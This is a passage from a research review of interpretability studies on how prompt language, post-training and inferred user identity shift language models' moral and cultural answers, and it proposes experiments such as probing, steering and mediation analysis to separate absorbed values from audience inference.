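In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of seven pairs of base and chat models. For each of five moral foundations, they computed a direction in a model's activation space by averaging its activations over scenarios about that foundation and subtracting the average for a contrasting set. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty, for example, lay further along the loyalty direction than other posts.

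The test succeeded for all five foundations in all seven base models. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so some of the directions distinguished the posts only slightly. Post-training changed the directions differently in each model family. It increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B (by 0.35) and for sanctity in Mistral 7B (by 0.25), but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training selectively rewires it.

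This makes it plausible that a base model already contains moral representations that the prompt's language could activate. But a direction that picks out posts about authority shows only that the model can detect the topic. The model could detect authority equally well in Arabic and English but give it different weight in each, or give it no weight in either.

Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the models' activations and measured how much this changed their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. After post-training, the effect was about 3.5 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B (1.42 against 0.41) and about 20 times as strong in Mistral (2.62 against 0.13), but only between a quarter and half as strong in the Qwen models.

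These differences further undermine the third step of the argument. If an Arabic prompt moves the activations of base Llama and chat Llama equally far towards authority, the chat model's answers could shift more than three times as far as the base model's, even if its estimate of the user plays no part. A shift that grows after post-training may therefore come from a value the model absorbed in pretraining and now expresses more strongly. In Qwen, the same absorbed value would produce a smaller shift after post-training. The main experiments did not vary the prompt language, so this possibility is still unconfirmed.

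### When a failure to answer looks like a value

A base model may respond to a survey question with another question or with irrelevant text. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *From Surveys to Narratives* how such failures can be mistaken for a difference in values. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each on World Values Survey answers from one culture, then tested how well each version identified texts that annotators in that culture had labelled offensive.

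With training, the base model's average F1 score across ten cultures rose from 23.8 to 27.2 (out of 100), while its share of invalid answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the instructions, fell from 20.1% to 14.7%. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training made the model better at following instructions without necessarily improving its understanding of cultural values.

Another of their results supports this reading. If each version had learned its own culture's values, the Korean version should have done best on Korean texts, the Turkish version on Turkish texts, and so on, but they found no such pattern. However, following instructions better does not guarantee a better score. The instruction-tuned model's invalid answers fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but its score also fell, from 30.0 to 28.0. It had also started with slightly more invalid answers than the base model,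 so researchers need to check chat models for invalid answers too.

Like refusals, invalid answers could create a false gap between languages. Suppose a base model accepts divorce in 60% of its valid answers in both English and Arabic, but 5% of its English answers and 20% of its Arabic ones are invalid. A researcher who counts invalid answers as rejections will find 57% acceptance in English and 48% in Arabic. If post-training then teaches the model to give valid answers in both languages, the gap will vanish, and post-training will appear to have removed a value absorbed from Arabic text.

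Chat models can also hide a gap by giving neutral answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tested models on politicians' social media posts, found that instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers in all three model families it compared.

| Family | Neutral answers, base model | Neutral answers, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen | 5.1% | 16.2% |

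If a base model agrees with a statement 70% of the time in English and 50% in Arabic, the gap is 20 points. If its chat model turns a fifth of those answers neutral in each language, the figures become 56% and 40%, and the gap shrinks to 16 points, even if the balance between agreement and disagreement has not changed. Researchers should therefore report the gap with and without neutral answers, because the choice can reverse a result. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, instruction tuning made Qwen2.5-14B's answers less consistent when neutral and unsure answers counted (agreement between answers fell from 56.5% to 54.2%), but more consistent when they did not (it rose from 63.0% to 70.3%).

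### Measuring the same shift before and after post-training

A limited search found no study that measures how much the prompt language alone shifts a model's moral answers both before and after post-training. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) comes closest, because it analyses both "unaligned" and "aligned" models. It found very small differences between languages overall, and significant differences on particular issues in only three models. One of those three was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a chat model, so the study does not compare base models with chat models. It also covered only Western languages.

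A fair comparison would use the same questions, in the same words, for both models. Before each question, the experimenter could include a few answered examples, a technique called few-shot prompting, so that the base model can pick up the format. The examples should be on bland subjects such as tea or gardening, and their answers should cover the whole scale, because a run of disapproving answers could influence the next one.

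She should then score both models by the probability they give to each answer option, not by what they write. For a scale from 1 to 5, she multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results. Yu and colleagues scored their questionnaires in much the same way. She should report how much probability went to anything other than the five options. If the options received 90% of the probability in English and only 30% in Arabic, the Arabic score would be weak evidence of the model's values. She should also give both models comprehension questions and present the options in several orders.

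A chat model normally receives messages in a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. If the base model gets plain text and the chat model gets the template, any difference could come from the training or from the format, so the experimenter should test the chat model both ways. Suppose the gap between languages is 0.2 points in the base model, 0.2 in the chat model without the template and 0.6 with it. The extra 0.4 points then depend on the text being a message from a user to an assistant. That would fit audience inference, but the template also marks the reply as the assistant's, so author inference could produce the same result.

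The effect of post-training on the language gap is

(chat model in Arabic − chat model in English) − (base model in Arabic − base model in English).

Suppose the base model scores 3.2 in Arabic and 3.4 in English, and the chat model scores 3.2 and 3.8. The change in the gap is −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4, so post-training has widened it by 0.4 points. But only the English answer changed, becoming more tolerant, which looks more like a value installed in one language than deference to Arabic speakers. The experimenter should therefore report all four scores along with the difference.

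Finally, she should repeat the comparison, this time specifying the writer and reader. For the chat model, this means stating who the user is and who runs the advice service. The table gives the most likely explanation for each outcome if the earlier checks on translation, comprehension and scoring found no problems.

| Gap in the base model | Gap in the chat model | When the prompt specifies writer and reader | Most likely explanation |
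|---|---|---|---|
| Present | About the same | Gap remains in both models | Values absorbed in pretraining |
| Present | About the same | Gap disappears in both models | Guesses about the writer or reader, learned in pretraining |
| Present | Larger | Gap remains in both models | An absorbed value that the chat model expresses more strongly, or uneven post-training |
| Absent | Present only with the template | Gap disappears when the prompt identifies the user | Audience inference that post-training taught or brought out |
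| Absent | Present with and without the template | Gap remains | Post-training that changed the model's values more in one language |
| Present | Absent | No gap to explain in the chat model | Post-training that suppressed the shift, whatever its source |

The experimenter could learn more by testing a model between stages of post-training. OLMo's developers first train it on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If a gap that depends on the user's identity appeared only after the second stage, preference training would be the likely cause. If it appeared after the first, the model could have picked it up by imitating answers whose writers were trying to please their readers.

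Outside researchers can run this experiment only on model families whose developers release both the base and chat versions, such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. Anthropic has not released Claude's base models, so outside researchers cannot use the experiment to find out why Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian.

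## Measuring and editing the model's representation of the user

If the audience inference explanation is right, a Hindi prompt changes the model's estimate of who is asking, and that estimate changes the answer. Finding the estimate inside the model and holding it constant should then shrink the gap between the Hindi and English answers. In 2024, Jin and colleagues thought interpretability methods could not yet do this. Two later studies have done much of it in open-weight models, for attributes such as race, gender and age.

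### Training a probe and checking it

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a probe for nationality, a researcher collects prompts from users whose nationality she knows, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts nationality from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts she didn't use to train it.

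High accuracy means little by itself. If all the Indians in the training set wrote in Hindi and all the Americans in English, the probe could score 100% just by detecting the language. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is the best score that simple features of the input allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the whole input allows. The useful figure is

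(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a classifier that only counts words identifies nationality 80% of the time, the best possible accuracy from the full text is 95%, and the probe reaches 83%. The probe then achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement over word counting. Garg revisited four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their results.

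Even a probe that clearly beats its baseline shows only that the activations contain information about the user. The model might use that information to choose currencies and date formats but not to judge divorce, so researchers have to change the representation to find out whether its moral answers depend on it.

### Inferring a group from food and hobbies

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested how stereotypes affect what models infer about their users. The study ran 14,000 template-based conversations on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each simulated user opened with a greeting that either stated a demographic group or didn't, then asked for advice in six more messages. The messages mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The study covered 13 groups,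 defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status.

At four points in each conversation, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and applied a linear probe to the activations. They also measured surprisal, which is lowest for the group name the model gives the highest probability. Finally, they questioned the model directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for example by requesting a story about the user attending a festival from their culture.

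The researchers trained the probes only on the greetings, with an extra class for "no information", and accuracy reached 100% by the middle layers. A keyword search would have done as well, because the greetings either named the group or didn't. The probes were less reliable on longer conversations. When users gave no age and discussed only neutral topics, Gemma's probe classed all of them as children by the end, and Llama's classed 90% as children. A nationality probe would therefore need testing on the same kind of prompts as the moral questions.

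When users stated their group and kept to neutral topics, the models mostly retained it, although the accuracy of OLMo's age probe fell to 67%. When users did not state their group, stereotyped topics often changed how the models represented them, but the size of the change depended on the measure. The table shows the results for race at the end of the conversations.

| Model and topics | Probe predicts "Asian" | "Asian" has the lowest surprisal | Indirect answers that mention only Asian people |
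|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, neutral | 7.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Gemma, stereotypically Asian | 98.8% | 98.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama, neutral | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Llama, stereotypically Asian | 24.6% | 0.8% | 25.8% |

Both internal measures suggest that Gemma had inferred an Asian user, yet its answers hardly ever mentioned Asian people. Llama's answers changed much more than Gemma's, even though its internal measures changed much less. Some of Gemma's answers may have reflected the inference without being counted, because the keyword search missed answers that mentioned, say, Lunar New Year without naming a group. But a researcher who looked only at the probes would have wrongly concluded that Gemma adapts more visibly to its users.

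Asking the models directly did not help either. They named the stereotyped group in at most about 2% of answers, even when the other measures showed that the conversation had affected them.

### When the user has already stated another group

Neplenbroek and colleagues also had users state that they belonged to one group and then discuss topics associated with another. When users told Gemma they were white and then discussed stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classed 68% of them as Asian and 32% as white, whereas it classed them all as white after neutral topics. Llama's probe matched users' stated race more often in most combinations, and it classed 99% of Black users as Black after the same stereotypically Asian topics. It was less reliable on gender, classing 39% of women as men after they discussed stereotypically male interests.

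The answers changed less than the probes' outputs did. For the white users with Asian interests, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only Asian people rose from zero to 1.8%. For gender, mentions of the wrong group rose by 8 to 20 percentage points.

Some experiments vary the prompt language and the user's stated nationality independently. A user who writes in Hindi that she is Swedish states her nationality only once, while every word of the prompt is in Hindi, so the model may still represent her as Indian. An effect of the inferred audience could then look like an absorbed value. A probe could show how much of the inferred nationality remained after the statement.

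#### Steering with the probe's weights

To correct the models, Neplenbroek and colleagues multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a constant and added the result to the activations in ten of the later layers. In Gemma's conversations with men who had stereotypically female interests, "male" had the lowest surprisal 51% of the time before steering and 100% afterwards. The share of indirect answers that mentioned only men rose from 46% to 81%.

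After steering, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in 53% to 100% of conversations, depending on the model and combination. The paper reports a minimum of 77%, but its detailed results for Gemma and Llama include lower figures.

Steering also overcorrected. When men discussed neutral topics with Gemma, only about 57% of indirect answers mentioned just men, so 81% is well above normal. The overcorrection was far larger in OLMo. For white users with Asian interests, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned only white people from 15% to 89%, compared with 13% after neutral topics. An experimenter who steered this hard towards a nationality would exaggerate the user's identity instead of holding it constant.

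Removing an inference was harder than replacing it. When users had stated no group, steering towards "no information" generally failed, and it sometimes made answers mention the stereotyped group more often. In Llama, for example, mentions of Hispanic people rose from 34% to 42%.

### Finding the effect and removing it

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) started from a change in the model's answers and looked for its source in the activations. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with matched versions of the same five-turn dialogue. In one version, every user message contained a demographic cue, such as a reference to Kwanzaa. In another, neutral phrases replaced the cues. Both versions ended with a request for five film recommendations. The cues covered nine groups: Black, Asian and white; male and female; and child, adolescent,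 adult and older adult.

The cues significantly changed the recommendations in four to seven of the nine conditions, depending on the model. Black and child cues had an effect in all five models, while white cues had no effect in any of them.

To locate the effect, the researchers copied the activations at the last token of the cued prompt into the neutral prompt, one layer at a time. They then measured how close this brought the model's next-token probabilities to those for the cued prompt:

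share recovered = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued).

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If *D* is 0.40 between the neutral and cued prompts and 0.10 after the copying, that layer recovers 75% of the effect. The layers that recovered most varied with the model and the cue. In the top ten layers, the size of the difference between cued and neutral activations correlated with how much the recommendations changed, at up to 0.87.

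This locates the effect but doesn't show that the model inferred anyone's identity. By the last token, a model has gathered information from the whole prompt, so copying that token's activations can carry over the conversation's topic as well as any estimate of the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, the model might suggest films about Black culture because of the topic alone.

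They next tried to remove the effect, in three of the five models. For each attribute they averaged the difference between cued and neutral activations to get a direction *v* of length one, and then changed each activation *h* to

h′ = h − α(v · h)v.

Setting *α* = 1 removes the part of the activation that lies along *v*, while *α* = 5, the strongest setting tested, reverses that part and makes it four times as large.

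When the dialogue contained both race and age cues, exact removal of the race direction in Qwen3-8B lowered the share of films associated with a race by 5.9 percentage points, or about 0.3 films in a list of five. A random edit of the same size did not lower it. The strongest removal setting lowered it by 12.8 points. Telling the model to ignore race lowered it by 4.9 points, only slightly less than exact removal did.

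Some edits also affected attributes other than their target. In Qwen3-8B, a strong edit to race cut race-associated films by 13.0 points and age-associated films by 10.4, apparently because the model's representations of different attributes overlap. In contrast, removing the gender direction from Mistral 7B cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points and left race-associated films almost unchanged.

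### What carries over to prompt language

Both studies used conversations written in English, and neither included nationality among its groups or asked for moral verdicts. Their methods could be used to study the effect of prompt language, and the studies provide evidence that a model's activations can change with cues about a user who has not stated an identity. They do not show that prompting in Hindi makes a model represent its user as Indian, or that such a representation affects what the model says about divorce.

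In a small pilot, *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 15 prompts in Spanish and the same 15 in English. Some prompts named something unmistakably Colombian, some contained one subtle clue, and some contained none. The researchers used a second model, rather than a probe, to describe Qwen's activations in words. The descriptions mentioned Colombia for up to 20% of the prompts with a subtle clue, depending on how much of the prompt Qwen had processed, and for none of the neutral prompts.

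The pilot pooled the two languages, so it does not show whether Spanish alone made a difference. The describing model's output also includes false details, and it sometimes named Spain or Turkey when the prompt suggested Colombia. Potes Velasco and colleagues cite a case from Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which a model represented a user as Russian several tokens before any clear clue in the wording. The cause was mislabelled training data.

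### A direct test of the user representation

A researcher could combine these methods in a mediation analysis, which would estimate how much of a language-only shift passes through the model's representation of the user. For Hindi and English, the steps would be as follows.

1. Train a probe for nationality on prompts from Indian, American and Brazilian users, with equal numbers of each writing in Hindi and in English. The language then gives no clue to nationality, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting it.
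2. Run the probe on moral questions that say nothing about the user. If its estimate that the user is Indian doesn't rise when the question is in Hindi, there is nothing to mediate. As a second check, the researcher can use a task from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), in which the model fills in a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user, with fields such as country of origin.
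3. Find a direction for nationality by subtracting the average activations for American users from those for Indian users within each language. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) builds steering directions in this way for 13 user attributes. Then steer English prompts along it. If the moral answers stay the same, either the model does not use nationality for these questions or the direction is wrong.
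4. Ask the questions in Hindi, but set the activations along that direction to their average value for the same question in English.
5. Compare the gap between the languages before and after the edit, and repeat the comparison with random edits of the same size.

Step 4 sets the representation to a measured value because adding a fixed amount can overshoot, as it did in OLMo. Removing the direction would set its value to zero, which may not be how the model represents a user it has no information about.

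Suppose the model rates the acceptability of divorce at 3.8 in English and 3.2 in Hindi, and the edit raises the Hindi rating to 3.6. The gap has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, so the share that passed through the user representation is

1 − 0.2 / 0.6 = 2/3.

The researcher should also run the edit in reverse, setting the nationality direction in English prompts to its value in Hindi prompts. If the effects of the two routes are additive, the English rating should fall by 0.4. If it falls by only 0.1, the model relies more on the user's nationality in Hindi than in English, and the two-thirds figure holds only for Hindi prompts.

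#### What could make the estimate wrong

The calculation assumes that the edit leaves the model's representation of the language intact. Hindi and Indian nationality often appear together in the training text, so their representations probably overlap, as race and age seem to in Qwen. Neplenbroek and colleagues noticed that Llama sometimes replied in Spanish to users who said they were Hispanic. If an edit to nationality also weakened the model's representation of Hindi, it would weaken any values that Hindi activates. The researcher should check that a language probe gives the same result before and after the edit, and that the model still understands the question.

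The edit also has to change every copy of the inferred identity. A model may represent nationality at several layers and tokens, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect, and later layers can recompute it from the Hindi words. After the edit, the researcher should train a new probe to see whether it can still tell Indian users from Brazilian ones when both write in Hindi. Yan and colleagues did not run this check on their edits.

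These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. The edit would shrink the gap from 0.6 to 0.2 if the gap came entirely from absorbed values and the edit accidentally removed two-thirds of their effect, or if it came entirely from audience inference and the edit removed only two-thirds of that effect.

Nationality is only part of what a model might infer from Hindi. It might also infer that the user is religious or that she disapproves of divorce, and editing nationality could leave both inferences in place. The researcher could train another probe on the user's expected opinion and edit that too. Editing nationality might also change who the model takes the adviser to be, which would mix the effect of inferences about the author into the result. Naming the same adviser in every prompt would reduce this risk.

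The researcher needs to check the test on models where she knows the right answer. She could train one copy of a small model to be stricter about divorce whenever the prompt is in Hindi, and another to be stricter with Indian users in any language. The estimated share should be close to zero in the first copy and close to one in the second. If the method cannot distinguish the two copies, its results for a commercial chat model would mean very little.

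## Looking for value representations that change with language

If a model has absorbed different values from text in different languages, some representation of those values should change with the prompt language even when its estimate of the user stays fixed. The mediation test measures the part of the shift that passes through the user representation. Researchers can also look for the values directly, but they first have to decide what would count as a moral belief inside a model.

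Researchers can train a probe for factual claims on statements that everyone agrees are true or false, such as "Paris is in France", but a moral claim such as "Divorce is wrong" has no agreed label. A probe trained on people's judgments learns what those people approve of, while one trained on the model's own verdicts learns to predict the model's answers.

We can say that a model has a belief about divorce, in a limited sense, if a direction in its activations predicts its verdicts across many wordings and steering along that direction changes those verdicts. Prediction alone is not enough, because the direction that best detects a value may not be the one that best changes the model's answers. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained probes that recognised whether a response expressed a given value, with an F1 score of about 0.95. But steering Qwen2.5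 7B with the probes' weights raised its scores on a values questionnaire by only 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 for a simpler direction obtained by subtracting average activations.

### What a culture approves and what a model chooses

GPT-5.4's predictions of national opinion differed from its advice, so a probe that detects disapproval of premarital sex may be detecting only the model's representation of Egyptian opinion.

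To separate this knowledge from the model's own verdicts, a researcher could collect statements on which the model's verdict differs from its prediction of what most Egyptians think. She would train one probe on the verdicts and another on the predictions, then steer the model along each probe's direction. Steering along the prediction direction should change the model's predictions about Egyptians but not its own verdicts. If it also changed the advice the model gave to Egyptian users, the model's knowledge of their opinions would be shaping that advice, which is the audience inference explanation.

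### Values expressed with and without a prompt

Han and colleagues compared two ways a chat model can express a value. In intrinsic expression, the model expresses the value without any instruction. In prompted expression, the system prompt names the value, for example "You value Stimulation". They used the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include tradition, power, benevolence and self-direction.

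They had models respond to 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, with either an empty system prompt or one that named a value. GPT-4o-mini then marked whether each response expressed the value. When someone asked how to increase their salary, for instance, advice to seek promotion and lead projects counted as expressing achievement. For each condition, the researchers calculated a value vector:

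*v* = average activation in responses that express the value − average activation in responses that do not.

Each value's intrinsic and prompted vectors partly overlapped. The shared parts for the ten values formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, in which benevolence lies near universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and opposite achievement. The differences between the two vectors formed no such circle. The shared part therefore seems to represent something about what the values mean.

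To see what was left without the overlap, Han and colleagues removed from each vector whatever pointed along the other. For the intrinsic vector, this gives

remainder = *v*ᵢ − [(*v*ᵢ · *v*ₚ) / (*v*ₚ · *v*ₚ)] *v*ₚ,

where *v*ᵢ is the intrinsic vector and *v*ₚ the prompted one. If *v*ₚ were (1, 0) and *v*ᵢ were (0.8, 0.6), the remainder would be (0, 0.6).

They tested the vectors by steering Qwen2.5 7B while it answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has a six-point scale. In English, the full intrinsic vector raised the score for the target value by 1.86 points on average, and its remainder raised it by 0.23. The prompted vector raised it by 2.44 and its remainder by 1.31. Most of the intrinsic vector's effect on the questionnaire therefore came from the part it shares with the prompted vector, whereas the prompted vector's remainder also had a substantial effect. This asymmetry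 depends on the format. When the same model answered in free text, the two remainders had nearly equal effects, at 0.57 and 0.52 points on a ten-point scale.

The part added by prompting seems to include a general tendency to follow instructions, because it pointed in a similar direction for all ten values and also made models comply more with instructions unrelated to values. The remaining intrinsic part made responses more varied. Neurons associated with it tended to respond more to situations than to the names of values. For achievement, these situations included effort and setbacks.

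#### How close this comes to held and performed values

Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to contrasting, inside a model, the values it holds with the values it performs. One might predict that an Arabic prompt will act like the intrinsic vector if it activates absorbed values, and like the prompted vector if the model is adapting to its audience.

But audience inference relies on clues in the message, not on an instruction to adopt a value, and the messages in this experiment came from real users. If a model gave a more traditional answer because the user sounded religious, that answer would count as intrinsic. The intrinsic vector could therefore include accommodation to the audience, which a researcher wants to separate from absorbed values.

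A closer test would replace the system prompt with information about the user. In one condition, the user could say that she comes from a traditional family, and in the other, that she doesn't. The researcher could then extract a vector for tradition from each condition and check which better matches the change produced by translating the prompt into Arabic.

#### Using English vectors in other languages

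Han and colleagues also took vectors derived from English responses and applied them to translated questionnaires. The table shows how much the intrinsic vectors changed scores on the six-point scale, averaged over the ten values.

| Model and steering strength | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, strength 4 | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
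| Llama 3.1 8B, strength 2 | +1.22 | +1.20 | +1.14 | +1.52 | +0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strength 4 | +1.54 | −0.29 | +0.91 | +1.91 | −0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, strength 2 | +0.80 | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.04 | −1.61 |

Where English vectors produced the largest gains, they worked about as well in Spanish and French as in English. In the smallest model, they failed in every language except English. Such failures are hard to interpret because they can depend on the steering strength. Llama's Chinese score rose by 1.20 points at one strength but fell by 0.29 at double that strength, so strong steering may have disrupted its answers in Chinese. A researcher who tried only the higher strength might have concluded that Llama has a separate set of values for Chinese.

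Even successful transfer doesn't show that a model has the same values in every language. English and Arabic could share a direction for tradition while the model's activations lie further along it in Arabic. A language could therefore activate an absorbed value without having its own direction for it. To detect this, researchers have to measure where the activations lie as well as whether steering works.

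### Chinese social values in six languages

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured models' choices and the effect of steering. They studied twelve values that the Chinese government promotes, including patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. They had DeepSeek write dilemmas based on topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Each dilemma had one action that upholds a value and another that conflicts with it. Reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas, which the researchers translated from Chinese into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

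Each model rated how much the value-upholding action resembled what it would choose itself. The prompt included an instruction not to judge by general social values or by what is correct, so the question was meant to measure the model's own choice rather than its knowledge of Chinese opinion. The table gives the average scores before steering in four of the languages. Higher scores mean more support.

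| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

None of the four models supported these values most strongly in Chinese. This counts somewhat against the idea that models absorbed a cluster of Chinese values from Chinese text, though the values the government promotes may differ from those people express in Chinese text. Mistral's low score may also reflect weaker Chinese, since it learned mainly from English. In one dilemma, a county governor must decide whether to allow resorts that would damage wildlife habitats. When asked about allowing them in the name of local freedom, Mistral gave a rating of 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. The researchers chose this example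 from the model that varied most.

The differences also depend on the measure. Qwen3's ratings varied by almost five points across the four languages, but its average probability of choosing the value-upholding action stayed between 61.7% and 62.7%.

Xu and colleagues computed a vector for each value by subtracting the average activations for actions that conflict with the value from those for actions that uphold it. The vectors are therefore based on which actions the value system approves, regardless of which the model would choose. On new dilemmas, they distinguished the two kinds of action with 84% accuracy on average. Vectors from the Chinese dilemmas also raised ratings in five other languages, which the researchers interpret as a sign that value representations are partly shared across languages.

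The vectors may represent something less specific than Chinese values. The conflicting actions often involved personal gain, laziness or favouring relatives, which people in many countries would condemn. A vector that distinguishes public-spirited choices from selfish ones should transfer between languages even if the model has separate representations of more contested values. The rating prompt showed only the action that upheld the value, so a vector that made the model endorse any proposed action would also raise the scores. A better test would use dilemmas that set patriotism against personal freedom and have the model rate both actions.

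### Value neurons found in English and Chinese

An earlier study from the same university looked for individual neurons associated with the same twelve values. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, gave four models stories in English and Chinese, together with the possible choices and an explanation of why one was right. They counted how often each neuron was active for each value, then rescaled the twelve frequencies so that they added up to 1. A neuron's entropy is

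−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is its share of activity for value *k*. A neuron that responds to only one value has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to all twelve has the maximum, about 2.48 with natural logarithms. The researchers selected the neurons with the lowest entropy, set their activations to zero and asked the models how strongly they supported each choice.

Switching off the neurons for a value usually reduced support for that value more than for others. Neurons selected with Chinese stories had a larger effect than those selected with English ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that Chinese text gives a stronger signal for Chinese values. But they selected 2% of all neurons for Chinese and only 1.5% for English, and switching off a third more neurons could explain some of the difference.

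The study also reports how much the neurons for different values overlap within each language. In both Chinese and English, for example, the neurons for justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily. This is weak evidence of whether the model uses the same neurons for justice in both languages. To find out, researchers could switch off the neurons they found with Chinese stories while the model answers in English. If the model represents justice separately in each language, its support for justice should fall much less than when it answers in Chinese with the same neurons off.

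Together, the steering results suggest that models of about seven billion parameters or more share at least part of their value representations across languages. This fits what Farid and colleagues found: models' moral reasoning went through broadly similar stages in all six languages, even where the verdicts differed. These results do not show whether smaller, language-specific parts of the representations account for some of those differences.

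### Language, stated country and cultural knowledge

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, examined what determines which culture's answer a model gives. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green, the usual colour in Japan, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model could give the Japanese answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

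They tested this on 11,974 questions with two options, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. When the United States was the country being tested, the American option counted as the local one. Some questions were about customs, such as the most common alcoholic drink "around here". Others were about which of two names was probably the user's, or which city the user probably lived in. They crossed the prompt language with a stated country.

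| | No country stated | "I live in Turkey" |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | Neutral baseline | Explicit localization |
| Question in Turkish | Implicit localization | Language and country both point to Turkey |

The researchers define the explicit–implicit gap as

P(local answer | English question with the country stated) − P(local answer | translated question alone).

Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya 8B, which was designed to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps, averaging 35 points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in the 27B version. The two conditions differ in language as well as in stated country, so some of the gap may come from weaker comprehension of Bengali or Turkish.

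Putting just one word, such as "baklava" or "rickshaw", before the translated question removed much of the gap. But stating the country made the stories and recipes that models wrote more alike and more stereotyped.

#### Finding the layers that matter

Veselovsky and colleagues then used activation patching, the method Yan and colleagues applied to film recommendations, to find which layers of Gemma 2 9B determine the culture its answer reflects. Suppose an English question offers "1. George" and "2. Sergey" as common local names, and the model answers 1. The Russian version labels the same names A and B. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the Russian prompt into the English prompt, one layer at a time.

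Because the labels differ, the model's answer shows what the copied activation contains. If the model still answers 1, the copy had no effect. If it answers B, the copy carried over the finished Russian answer. If it answers 2, the copy changed the culture, but the English prompt still determined the label. Answer 2 became more likely from around layer 23, and this effect faded by layer 30.

They repeated the test by copying activations from a question with a stated country into the same question without one. The effect was stronger but appeared in the same layers. This is consistent with the prompt language and a stated country working through the same mechanism, as one would expect if the language mattered mainly as a clue to where the user lives. However, two different mechanisms could operate in the same layers.

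#### Steering towards a culture

The researchers built a steering vector for Turkey by taking the model's average activations on prompts that included "I live in Turkey" and subtracting its average activations on prompts that didn't state a country. Vectors built from English prompts also worked in other languages. A vector built only from questions about names also improved answers about cities and customs, so it represented more than a list of Turkish names.

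The Turkish vector may not have represented Turkey very precisely. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance, it produced the dabke, which the model described as coming from the Levant. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from southern India.

Finally, the researchers averaged the vectors for all countries but one and tested the result on that country. If it worked, this "universal" vector would make the model use the culture associated with the prompt language without specifying which one. In the two-option test, though, it might only have pushed the model away from American answers. Consistent with this, the best result for the United States came from subtracting the vector instead of adding it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with five options, each from a different culture.

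| Culture | Share of local answers with language alone | With the universal vector | With the culture's own vector | With the country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 54% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 29% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 57% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 44% | 53% | 84% |
| United States | 22% | 37% | 60% | 85% |

On average, the universal vector recovered about a quarter of the improvement that came from stating the country. The researchers picked the best layer and strength for each culture, which may inflate these results. They call the evidence for a universal vector preliminary.

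### Does a shared direction rule out separate clusters?

None of these questions asked for a moral verdict. The questions about names and cities directly tested whether the model could guess who was asking, an ability that the audience-inference explanation requires, but they did not test whether that guess changes the model's values.

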